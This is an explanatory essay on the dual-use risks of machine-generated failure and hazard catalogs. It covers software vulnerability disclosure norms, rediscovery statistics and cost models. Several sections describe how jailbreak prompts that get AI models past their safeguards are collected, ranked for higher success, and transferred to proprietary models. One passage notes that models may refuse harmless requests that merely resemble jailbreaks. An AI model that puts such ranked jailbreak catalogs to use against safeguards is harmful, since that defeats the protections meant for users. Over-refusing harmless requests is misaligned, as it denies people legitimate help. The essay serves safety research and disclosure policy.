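# Dual-use risks of automatically generated failure and hazard catalogs

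## What is a machine-generated failure catalog, and who can use it?

A failure catalog, or hazard catalog, is a record of ways to make a system fail or cause harm. The system might be a web browser, a chatbot, or the software a DNA manufacturer uses to check orders for dangerous sequences. Engineers have kept such records by hand for decades. The best-known public one in computing, the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, gives each software flaw an identifying number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Machines now do much of the searching for failures. A generator, the model or program that produces candidate entries, can propose thousands of them in the time a person needs to check a few.

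Most people who build failure catalogs want to fix something. But anyone who reads an entry, not just the manufacturer, learns how the product breaks. This makes catalogs dual-use, meaning they can help people attack a product as well as protect it. Whoever holds a catalog has to decide whether to publish it, report the failures privately to the people who can fix them, share it with a few approved readers, or keep it secret.

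That choice has come up in three fields. Software catalogs record flaws in programs, which the programs' maintainers can usually correct. Jailbreak catalogs record prompts that get an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, and researchers have already published large datasets of them. Catalogs in biology and chemistry record hazardous designs, such as the toxic molecules that a drug-discovery model generated in an experiment published in 2022. These designs may exploit weaknesses in the human body, which can't be corrected the way software flaws usually can.

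### Failures, hazards and exploits

These fields took their vocabulary from separate professions, and the meanings of the terms partly overlap. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, and a fault as the cause of a failure. A vulnerability is a fault inside the system that lets something outside do harm, and it can lie dormant for a long time before anything fails.

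NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US standards agency's flaw database, gives the CVE program's definition of a vulnerability, which covers only weaknesses in software or hardware logic that, when exploited, damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A broader definition, any flaw in a system that someone could use to cause harm, suits a subject that also includes chatbots and DNA screening.

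An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes work. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, describes the step from a first demonstration to a reliable exploit as technically demanding, because modern operating systems have defenses that force an attacker to chain several small weaknesses together.

A hazard need not involve a failure. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for analyzing accidents before they happen, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside it. A crew can fly a working aircraft into a hillside. A hazard also need not end in a loss, as when a chemical plant releases toxic material while the wind is blowing away from the town.

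AI testers use "hazard" to mean a category of harm, such as violent crime or self-harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well chatbots resist manipulation, distinguishes the hazard from the attack, which is the mechanism that elicits the harmful answer. The same attack can be used to elicit harmful answers across many hazards. NIST's glossary (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which a user tries to get around the restrictions on a model's output. Searching for jailbreaks or other flaws with the developer's permission is called red teaming.

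### What one entry contains

A hypothetical heating controller, the small computer that switches a household boiler on and off, goes wrong on the autumn night when the clocks go back. A full catalog entry for this fault would name the controller's model and software version. It would describe the trigger, which is someone changing the target temperature during the repeated hour. It would rate the severity, perhaps as medium, because the boiler then burns until morning. It would include a working demonstration, here a settings file that reproduces the fault in a simulator. Finally, it would suggest a fix, which is to keep time internally in a form that clock changes do not affect.

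Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields used to record flaws that the company's Claude models find in open-source software. These fields include the project, the class of bug, its location in the code, severity ratings, a description, steps to reproduce the bug, and a digital fingerprint of the file that demonstrates it.

Each field added to a catalog entry makes it more dangerous, because it removes some of an attacker's work. Someone who knows only that a certain controller has a flaw still has to find it, and the trigger shows them where to look. The severity rating contains no technique, but in a list of hundreds it helps an attacker decide which flaws are worth the effort. A working demonstration removes most of the remaining work, though a demonstration in a simulator is still some way from a method that works reliably in other people's houses. The manufacturer wants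 the fix more than any other field, but a precise fix also shows exactly what was wrong, which helps anyone attacking controllers whose owners have not installed it.

Maple and colleagues propose judging jailbreak findings by whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially cuts the effort, expertise or resources someone needs to exploit it. This test works just as well for findings about boilers.

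The two sides also differ in which fields they can use. Anyone can use a trigger, but only someone with the right and the means to change the controller's software can use the fix. A homeowner can still use a warning to leave the thermostat alone on one night of the year, without needing the settings file or the fix.

### How a machine fills the catalog

The generator first proposes inputs, say 10,000 combinations of sensor readings, timetables and button presses. The target (the system under test) runs on each one, preferably in a simulator. A judge then scores every result. For a heating controller, the judge can be a simple rule that flags any run in which the boiler is still burning ten minutes after the room has reached its set temperature. A program merges duplicates, since forty flagged runs may all result from the same clock change, and people review some of what remains.

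Merging duplicate findings is harder than it sounds. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, largely because many of the flaws it had reported turned out to duplicate its other findings.

The loop is much the same when the target is a chatbot. Maple and colleagues picked 264 plainly harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazard categories, and transformed them with attacks from published research and practitioners' reports. They then gave both versions to eight models. Some models answer harmful requests without any manipulation, so a tester who skipped the plain versions would blame the attacks for failures they did not cause. Across all the models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain versions to 18.65% for the transformed ones.

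In that benchmark, a group of language models scores each answer on whether it treats the harmful behavior as acceptable and whether it gives usable help. A high score on either normally counts as a violation. Judging answers this way is far less certain than monitoring a boiler. When nine people labeled the same 40 answers, their reliability was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two scores behind that verdict.

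Errors by the judge decide what the catalog is worth. Suppose that 1% of the 10,000 heating tests are real failures, which makes 100. A judge that catches 90% of them finds 90 and misses 10. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 runs, it adds 198 false alarms:

90 real + 198 false = 288 reports, and 90 / 288 ≈ 31%

A judge that correctly classifies 98% of healthy runs is still wrong in more than two-thirds of its failure reports, because healthy runs outnumber failures 99 to one. Repairing the controller raises the share of false reports by making real failures rarer. If failures fall to 0.1% of tests, only 9 of the same judge's roughly 209 reports are real failures.

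At 20 minutes per report, the manufacturer's staff need 96 hours to review all 288, and they spend 66 of those hours on false reports. Ten failures still go unrecorded. False reports hinder an attacker who obtains the unreviewed list much less, because one working failure may be enough. Someone who tries the reports in random order will need about three attempts on average to find a real failure, compared with about 99 when drawing from the original 10,000 tests, so even this very noisy list shortens the attacker's search about thirtyfold.

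The comparison assumes that an attacker can use any failure in the catalog. Noise in the catalog is a bigger problem for an attacker who needs a particular failure or who risks discovery with every failed attempt. Defenders can also automate much of the checking when tests are easy to rerun and give clear results.

Real judges vary widely in accuracy. Against human labels, the judge that Maple and colleagues used passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as harmful. In the heating example, those rates would produce a catalog of 84 real failures and about 3,750 false alarms. The 37.9% rate cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge with these error rates would flag at least 37.9% of all answers, and this one flagged only 18.65% of the answers to attack prompts. The hand-labeled sample was presumably harder to judge than the rest. Software failures are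 easier to judge, since a crash either happens again or does not. In the November 2026 count by Anthropic (2026), outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed, out of 37,966 candidates.

### Information hazards

The usual term for this danger, "information hazard," comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the definition covers only true information, 90 of the 288 heating reports can be information hazards, and the rest are a nuisance.

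Bostrom sorted such hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person can work out; sometimes just showing that a thing is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a particularly potent possibility, even one already in the open literature. A single catalog can contain all three. The settings file for the heating controller is data, the remark that the controller mishandles repeated hours is an idea, and a severity ranking of flaws that anyone could already look up draws attention to the worst of them.

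A catalog can create an attention hazard even if everything in it was already public, which weakens a common defense of publication. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary who wants the best one faces what Bostrom calls a "vast search task". A list of the most promising ones shortens that search. This also means that the better defenders focus on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions would be to an enemy.

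None of this settles whether to publish. Bostrom classified the harms but expressly left aside how common they are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He also saw a risk in secrecy, since an adversary who notices someone trying to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more work into it.

### What a collection adds to its entries

A catalog of 90 failures is more useful to both attackers and defenders than 90 separate entries. The most obvious reason is that its maker does the search once, and every later reader can copy the result. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues at Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University built a safety test this way in *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025). They ran existing attack methods against four small open models, pooled the resulting prompts, and selected from the pool. Most of the work went into building the list, and testing another model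 only required running it.

A collection also allows ranking. Prompts chosen at random from the pool succeeded 53.1% of the time on average across ten test models. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose the prompts that had succeeded against the most small models, out of four, the average rose to 81.8%. The whole gain came from sorting existing prompts, which requires many entries and a record of how each one performed.

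However, ranking prompts by overall success barely increased the range of harmful aims they could achieve. On an average model, at least one prompt succeeded for 66.7% of the aims under random selection and for 66.9% under ranking. Selecting the best prompts for each aim raised this to 85.4%, with an average success rate of 73.3%. Testers want this breadth because they will not learn about weaknesses the catalog misses. An attacker with one fixed aim would also prefer a catalog sorted by aim, while an attacker content with any success would prefer the top of the ranked list.

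Patterns in a collection can carry over to targets that its makers never tested. The prompts chosen on four small models also worked on 13 others, including newer and proprietary systems. A catalog built against freely downloadable models can therefore reveal weaknesses in commercial ones, and withholding only the entries that name a commercial product would not protect that product. But transfer has limits. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates. They suggest that newer models may be less susceptible to old attacks and that studies disagree about what counts as success.

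Finally, a collection can serve as training material. The 90 heating failures, set against the healthy runs, could be used to train a new generator to propose likelier inputs, or a monitoring program to recognize trouble early. One entry is not enough for either. For defensive uses, Maple and colleagues warn that developers may train a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. Three of the eight models in their benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers to the attack prompts than to the same requests in plain form. Such refusals are one possible explanation, but the models may also have failed to understand the transformed requests, or the judge may have made mistakes. A model trained this way would do well against the attacks in the catalog but might do no better against one that looked different.

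## What rules did software security adopt for sharing dangerous findings?

Most security researchers now practice coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the product's maker first and tells the public only after the maker has had time to fix it. These rules came out of a long dispute between the people who find flaws and the companies that have to repair them, over who should be told and how soon. The dispute began long before machines did much of the searching.

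### How the rules arose

In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, spread across the early internet and hit about 6,000 computers. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) describes how two people at DARPA, a US military research agency, spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating two universities' efforts to stop it. They did not want to do that again, and within weeks the agency had founded a Computer Emergency Response Team, with a coordination center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA (1988) explained that no single organization could keep experts on every kind of computer and network, so the center would connect people who had a problem with people who could solve it. CERT/CC still takes reports of flaws and passes them to vendors, the companies or projects that make the software.

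According to security writer Bruce Schneier's essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), companies used to ignore private reports of security flaws, and some threatened the researchers with legal action. Researchers then tried announcing that a flaw existed without giving the details, but companies called such flaws "theoretical" and went on ignoring them. Companies started fixing flaws only once researchers published everything. Publishing the details of a flaw to everyone as early as possible is called full disclosure. Much of this publishing happened on Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993, and later on Full Disclosure, a list that began in 2002 and took its name from the practice.

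CERT/CC partly adopted the position of those who favored publishing flaws. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) announced on Bugtraq that the center would make each flaw public 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch, except in unusual cases. Government Technology noted that the center would still not publish exploits.

Several destructive worms spread in 2001. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's security response center, put part of the blame on researchers who published step-by-step instructions for exploits. By mid-November he had announced a coalition to put his ideas into practice (Schneier 2001, *Crypto-Gram*).

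Vendors came to call their preferred practice "responsible disclosure," a name that implied other practices were irresponsible. Under most vendors' definitions, the finder told only the vendor and then waited for a patch, however long that took. In *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Microsoft dropped the name, conceding that "responsible" was subjective. It also allowed the finder and the vendor to publish details before a patch was ready if attackers were already using the flaw.

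### The case for full disclosure and the case against

Schneier argues that a software company has little reason to spend money fixing a flaw nobody has heard of, because the flaw hurts users much more than it hurts the company. The company will, however, spend money to end bad publicity. Attackers can find flaws by themselves, so secrecy does little to protect users.

Writing for Microsoft, Miller (2007) argued in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Protects Users* that rushing a patch makes it worse. A vendor with enough time can reproduce the flaw on every supported system, look for similar mistakes in the surrounding code and test the patch. Once the details are public, attacks may follow within days or hours, so the vendor skips some of these steps and its customers may have to install a second update later.

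Miller, though, was describing a vendor that is already at work, while Schneier was complaining about vendors that had never started. The two pieces agree more than their titles suggest. Schneier favored giving vendors a head start, as long as they still faced the threat of publication. The remaining dispute was over who decides when the vendor's time is up.

Culp pointed out that every one of the worms exploited a flaw for which someone had published instructions, and that some reused the published code down to the file names. Vendors had released patches before the worms appeared, in some cases a year earlier, so publishing the instructions had not frightened users into installing the patches. In Culp's view, an administrator does not need to know how a flaw works to protect against it, just as someone taking an aspirin does not need to know how to cause a headache.

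Supporters of publication reply that attackers get the details anyway. Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, has seen attackers study a patch and quickly work out what it repairs, while defenders seldom have the resources to do the same. Withholding the details would then mostly keep them from defenders. This argument works well for skilled attackers but poorly for people who copied code with the file names intact, since they would presumably have had trouble writing their own.

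In *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game* (2007), Marcus Ranum, who had built early firewalls, doubted that publication had made anyone safer. He saw researchers chasing publicity and a gray market in exploits, and after more than ten years of this, the rate of new flaws looked pretty much constant to him. That rate is difficult to interpret because it depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws there are. Project Zero reports that one vendor came to respond 40% faster over seven years of reports, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team chose which vendors to mention, and even if these two are typical, they suggest only that pressure gets flaws fixed sooner, not that software has become safer, which was Ranum's question.

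### One disclosure from report to repair

Suppose the heating controller's clock-change fault is worse than it looked because a stranger can trigger it over the internet. The researcher who discovers this writes to the manufacturer, describes the trigger, encloses the demonstration and gives the date she will publish. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet until then, a period called an embargo.

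If the vendor does not answer, the person who found the flaw can turn to a coordinator. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how the center's staff check the report, decide whether to take it on, and try to reach the vendor themselves. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time.

The vendor reproduces the flaw and decides how urgent it is. Many large vendors issue CVE numbers for flaws in their own products, and under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* the center assigns one when no affected vendor has that authority. Until publication, the public CVE list shows only that the number is reserved.

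Writing the patch may take an afternoon, but testing it takes longer, because a patch that left one controller in a hundred unable to light the boiler could do more harm than the fault. The finder can help by checking that the patch fixes the fault.

On day 47, say, the manufacturer releases the patch with an advisory, a public notice of which models have the flaw, how serious it is and what owners should do. The CVE record becomes public, and NIST adds an entry to its own database. If the finder follows Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, she publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch, on day 77.

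Those 30 days give owners time to install the fix. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats deployment, when people apply the fix to systems in use, as a separate phase, and the vendor does not control it. Some controllers update automatically overnight, but others remain unpatched for years after the details become public on day 77.

### Why there is a deadline

Project Zero's researchers had let vendors set the disclosure date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Such delays are more dangerous when attackers also know of a flaw, and the team has increasing evidence that attackers find or buy many of the same ones.

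Another reason CERT/CC gives is that if no responsible body publishes, people who discover flaws often feel they have to go public themselves to make the vendor act. They may include a working exploit when they do.

How long to wait before publishing a flaw is a matter of judgment. CERT/CC has kept its period of 45 days from the first report because it considers that already hard for a large organization to meet and thinks a shorter period would not help. Google (2015) called its 90 days "middle-of-the-road" when the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers, allowed 120. OpenSSF's *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a model policy for open-source software, also sets a maximum of 90 days. Anthropic plans to cut its period from 90 days to 30 or 45, depending on severity, for flaws it reports from January 2027.

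Project Zero's rules are the most detailed. The table counts days from the report to the vendor.

| What happens | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a patch by day 90 | 30 days after the patch |
| The vendor needs up to 14 more days and gets a grace period | Day 120 |
| No patch by day 90, and none due by day 104 | Day 90 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw, and a patch comes by day 7 | 30 days after the patch |
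| Attackers are already using the flaw, and a patch comes in a 3-day grace period | Day 37 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw, and no patch comes | Day 7 |

Project Zero and the vendor can also agree to publish sooner. From February 2015, when the grace period began, to July 2025, the team counted 1,927 flaws under the 90-day deadline. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them in time and another 238 during the two-week grace period, and Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. Vendors therefore fixed four in five of the 298 flaws that missed the deadline within two weeks of it, which suggests that they do schedule their work around the deadline.

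Vendors object to those 60 cases. Microsoft (2015) argued that criminals exploit almost none of the privately reported flaws before a fix is out, but far more of the flaws that are published first. Project Zero answers that its reports usually cover only one of several steps in an attack, and that an attacker who can build the rest could generally have found a different flaw to start from. It adds that a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline. But the team makes this argument only for a small number of unfixed flaws, and it would be much harder to defend for thousands.

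### When several vendors share one flaw

A flaw in a chip or a widely used software library may affect dozens of products. If one vendor patches early, attackers can study its patch and attack the other vendors' customers, so the vendors need to release their patches on the same date, which the slowest vendor tends to determine. Someone also has to tell every vendor about the flaw, and each additional person who knows could leak it.

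Organizations disagree about how many people to tell about a vulnerability before it is made public. CERT/CC informs anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, often including vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected, and sometimes operators of critical infrastructure. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* includes a step for drawing up an embargo list of users to notify early. Project Zero by default does not share its reports with third parties, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches, and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

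Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors from several manufacturers, made all of these rules hard to follow. Project Zero allowed the embargo on them to last 216 days, one of ten exceptions it has made in about 2,100 cases. The news still came out six days before the agreed date in January 2018, after outsiders noticed unexplained changes to Linux's public source code.

Even after an orderly disclosure, a fix can be delayed as it passes between companies. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, described an "upstream patch gap", in which a chip company has a fix but the phone makers that use its chips have not yet built it into their own updates. Since July 2025 the team has therefore announced each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The notice gives the vendor, product, report date and deadline, but no technical details, so that phone makers know to ask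 the vendor about a fix.

The trial was still running on November 3, 2026, when Project Zero last updated *Reporting Transparency*. For 46 of the 57 reports on its list of closed cases, it was unknown when the first user's device received protection, which is roughly the problem Willis described. Six reports had passed their deadline without a fix. Five of those concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the oldest dated from March.

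Willis expected the notices to give attackers no real help, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws. That seems right for a single notice, but a cluster of notices shows attackers a promising place to search. Of the 44 reports still within their deadline, 25 concerned Apple's image codecs, the code that decodes pictures. Such a cluster is a mild case of what Bostrom called an attention hazard.

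### Why some exploit tools are public

Metasploit is a free collection of ready-made exploits, started by the researcher H. D. Moore in 2003. Companies use it, or hire others to use it, to test their own networks, and criminals use it too. Its defenders think its benefits outweigh the criminal use, because an administrator who has installed a patch on 3,000 machines needs to know which installations failed, and running the attack is a direct way to find out. Culp's comparison with aspirin fails in this case because people can tell whether a headache has gone, but an unpatched server may look exactly like a patched one.

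Project Zero publishes demonstration code for similar reasons. Administrators can use it to decide which patches are urgent, and security experts can use it to check a fix or learn to detect an attack. The team adds that in almost all cases an attacker would need to do substantial further work to use the code. That defense doesn't apply to Metasploit, whose exploits are useful because they are ready to run. The case for Metasploit depends more on timing, because once a patch exists, owners can protect themselves and skilled attackers can reconstruct the flaw anyway.

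As a middle course, Culp proposed that researchers build a tool to detect a flaw only if the tool is harmless and only a system's legitimate administrator can run it. A harmless check gives a company much of what it needs, but it is less convincing to a manager who doubts that the flaw matters, and it does not show whether the company's alarms would detect a real attack.

### What the rules take for granted

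These rules assume that the flawed software has a known maintainer. Without one, there is nobody to receive a private report or act on a deadline. For a vendor that will not respond, Microsoft suggested in 2010 a public notice with limited details, no demonstration and a workaround, which is sensible if users have a workaround.

The maintainer must also be able to fix the flaw. CERT/CC allows more time when the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system, but it still expects a repair. An embargo gives the maintainer time to write a patch. If no patch is possible, the choice between publishing and keeping silent remains when the embargo ends. Publication may then persuade people to stop using the product, if they can.

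Findings also have to arrive slowly enough for people to handle them. By July 2025, about eleven years after Google founded it, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under its 90-day deadline, an average of fewer than 200 a year. But in April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects with a 90-day maximum embargo, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the projects' processes were "bursting at the seams" because of the volume of reports (Stanley, 2026).

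The rules also depend on the finder being willing to wait. They don't stop someone who would rather sell a flaw or, as some governments do, keep it for use. An embargo also can't keep a flaw secret from someone who discovers it independently. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports the security expert Himanshu Anand's argument that the 90-day model assumes the first finder is probably the only one, and that this assumption is no longer true.

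## When does publishing help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing a flaw does harm if it tells attackers something they would not soon have learned anyway, and if they can use it before users are protected. It does good if people act on the warning. A simple formula weighs one against the other:

net benefit = harm defenders avert − (1 − q) × h × w

Here q is the chance that attackers already have the entry or will soon get it without the publisher's help, h is the harm they can do with it per day, and w is the number of days until a fix reaches users.

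Suppose strangers who know of the heating controller's fault can cost its owners $2,000 a day in wasted gas, w (the time a fix takes to reach the owners) is 60 days, and q is 0.25. Publishing then adds 0.75 × 2,000 × 60 = $90,000 of expected harm. If the warning saves $40,000 by persuading some owners to disconnect their controllers from the internet, publication does $50,000 more harm than good. If automatic updates cut w to 20 days, the added harm falls to $30,000, and publication does $10,000 more good than harm, provided the warning still saves as much. If no fix is possible, w is unlimited, and only a q close to 1 or a very useful warning could justify release.

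The model is crude. It includes only one effect of q and omits another, which is that when attackers already know about the flaw, a warning also protects people from attacks under way. It assumes harm stays constant and then stops all at once, but harm tapers off as users install the fix. It treats all attackers as one group, and it values entries one at a time, although a ranked collection is worth more than its separate entries. It also leaves out effects other than security, such as what other researchers might learn.

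### How likely is a second finder?

Much of q depends on rediscovery, the independent finding of the same flaw by someone else. If others find a flaw at a steady rate of r times a year, the chance that at least one of them does so during a 90-day embargo is

1 − exp(−r × 90/365)

The chance is about 1.5% at r = 0.06 and about 39% at r = 2. Both rates are illustrative. At the higher rate, cutting the embargo to 30 days would lower the chance to 15%.

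A catalog is harder to keep secret than a single flaw. With 90 independent entries, even the lower rate gives a 74% chance that someone finds at least one within 90 days.

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery. For the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of more than 200 exploits that a private group had built between 2002 and 2016 using zero-days, which are flaws with no public patch. They checked which of the flaws other people had since found and made public. The share was about 40% over the whole 14 years. When they divided the period into shorter windows and discarded the dead exploits after each, the median share was 5.76% for one-year windows and 0.87% for 90-day windows.

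The yearly figure became the study's best-known result, but it probably understates the risk to any one flaw. It is a median across windows whose values varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit survives 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public, using a model that assumes constant risk. That implies a risk of 1 − exp(−1/6.9), or 13.5% a year, more than twice the yearly figure. Part of the gap arises because the lifetime estimate uses 127 exploits, while the windows cover 192, including some whose status was uncertain.

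In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often a second, independent party reported a flaw that someone had already reported to the software maker. Of 2,679 records from Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7%) had at least one such duplicate. The rate ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL, which had only 57 records, to 21.9% for Android.

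| Data | Records | Rediscovered within about 90 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median of windows | 192 | 0.87% | 5.76% |
| The same group's exploits, as implied by a 6.9-year average life | 127 | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 1,798 | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 352 | 20.2% | 21.9% |

The steady-rate formula fails for the Chrome figures. A 10.2% yearly chance would imply 2.6% in 90 days, but the recorded figure is 9.5%. Most second reports came within a month of the first. Presumably some flaws are so easy to find that several people find them at about the same time, while others stay hidden for years. The records exaggerate this bunching, because hardly anyone reports a flaw after the patch is out. Still, anyone who bases an embargo on a yearly average will probably underestimate the risk in its first weeks.

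The studies disagree mainly because they followed different flaws. The private group kept flaws useful for breaking into systems, and its methods may have differed from those of people who report flaws to vendors. Many of those people use fuzzing, which means feeding a program junk data until it crashes, and two people with the same fuzzer can easily find the same crash. Herr and colleagues had to revise their first version partly because it had treated duplicates from Google's own testing system as independent finds. Duplication rates also vary with severity. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programs for flaw finders, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, against 28.1% in the next tier.

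Neither study could observe an attacker who finds a flaw and keeps quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that the RAND study measures how often flaws become public, which is not quite what worries critics of government secrecy. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, a company that supplies zero-days, estimated their average shelf life at about one year, not seven. All of these numbers predate the large-scale use of AI to find flaws.

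### Is finding flaws worthwhile at all?

Low rediscovery makes secrecy safer, and it also casts doubt on the search itself. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considered someone who is the first to find a flaw. If the finder tells the vendor, the vendor releases a patch and a public notice together, and attacks follow on users who have not installed the patch. Call their cost C_pub. If the finder keeps silent, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the flaw too, with probability p. Users then suffer a period of secret attacks, at cost C_priv, and the public attacks afterwards. Disclosure is cheaper only if

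p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Subtracting p × C_pub from both sides gives p × C_priv > (1 − p) × C_pub. This is the release model with different symbols. Here p replaces q, C_pub replaces h × w, and the expected cost of secret attacks is the harm averted.

The answer depends heavily on the period over which one measures p. Secret attacks would have to do about 16 times as much harm as public ones for disclosure to be worthwhile if p is the 5.76% that Ablon and Bogart found for one year, but only 1.5 times as much if p is the 40% they found over 14 years.

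If attackers eventually find every flaw, p is 1 and disclosure passes the test unless later harm counts for less than immediate harm. Rescorla discounted later harm, as economists do, so silence has some value because it postpones the harm. At a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if a flaw does at least 12% more total harm when an attacker finds it than when a friendly researcher does. At 12% a year, it has to do about 52% more. Rescorla doubted that the difference was that large, because secret attacks tend to come to light and users patch slowly whoever finds the flaw.

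Rescorla used 1,391 flaws from a public database to test whether finding flaws depletes the supply. If it does, flaws introduced in a given year should be found less often over time. Of the four yearly groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The most favorable reading gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion. If there is no depletion, p would be close to zero, and each disclosure would cause attacks that might otherwise never have happened.

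Critics disputed the assumption that people find flaws in random order. When one of them objected on a mailing list that his finds correlated strongly with other people's, Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open. The next year, Ozment examined Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and counted the flaws that the company credited to more than one finder. Herr and colleagues report that these made up just under 8% of the total. Ozment's later work with Stuart Schechter also found that reports of flaws in the old code of OpenBSD, an operating system, were declining, so the supply of flaws does shrink in at least one well-examined program.

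An 8% rate is well above zero, but it would not satisfy Rescorla's inequality unless secret attacks do more than 11 times as much damage as public ones. The stronger objection is that Rescorla compared only disclosure and silence. If the maker can fix a flaw without announcing it, users get the repair and attackers get less help, as Rescorla acknowledged. This works best for software that a company runs on its own servers, because attackers never receive the patch and so cannot reverse-engineer it. Rescorla also limited the argument to routine new examples of known kinds of flaw, and thought that research on new kinds or on automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

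### Attacks before and after disclosure

Whether secret attacks can outweigh public ones depends partly on how many there are of each. One team searched records of files downloaded on 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited known flaws, then checked which files had appeared before the flaws became public. According to the abstract posted in *Studying Zero-Day Attacks* (Schneier, 2012), the team found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known to be zero-days. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

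Both sides can use these results. Rescorla relied on an estimate that flaws leak about a month after attackers discover them, and 312 days is ten times as long. But the jump in volume suggests that C_pub is usually much the larger of the two, as Rescorla assumed. The number of attacks is a poor measure of harm, though, since it counts a break-in at a ministry the same as one on a home computer. The study also cannot separate the effect of published details from that of the patch, which attackers can also study.

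The content of a disclosure probably matters as much as the decision to publish. Rescorla cites work by Browne and colleagues in which intrusions stayed relatively low while attackers had only a description of a flaw, and rose dramatically once exploit tools were available. In the release model, adding a working exploit raises h, so publishing one needs a stronger justification than publishing a warning does.

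More recent data suggest that attackers are often active before a flaw is announced. In *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops* (2026), the security company GreyNoise counted 104 surges of scanning and attacks against network equipment from 18 vendors over 103 days. In 68 cases, the same vendor later published a flaw, a median of 11 days after the surge. GreyNoise's statistical tests ruled out coincidence. But a surge against a vendor's products does not prove that anyone knew of the flaw, since attackers also scan to map possible targets.

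Figures on how soon exploitation begins have a different bias. The two sets below leave out flaws that nobody exploited, so they overstate q for an ordinary catalog entry. Google's security firm Mandiant, as relayed in ProjectDiscovery's *The vulnerability curve bent with the AI curve*, put the average time from disclosure to first known exploitation at 63 days in 2018–19 and about minus 7 days in 2025. An average can be negative even when most exploitation starts after disclosure. In data from the company VulnCheck, relayed in Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics*, 29% of the flaws newly known to be exploited in 2025 had evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, and the other 71% had it only later.

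The harm can continue long after a patch exists. According to a government advisory quoted by Schneier (2024) in *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after disclosure, and the flaw then becomes less useful as people patch or replace their systems. A publisher who sets w at the date of the patch may therefore be wrong by a year or more.

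### What the threat of publication does

So far we have treated w as fixed, but vendors partly choose it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public-spirited planner who sets the length of an embargo and a vendor who decides when to patch. Much of the harm falls on users, as Schneier had pointed out, so the vendor typically patches later than would be best for society. The planner therefore shortens the embargo so that the vendor loses more by delaying.

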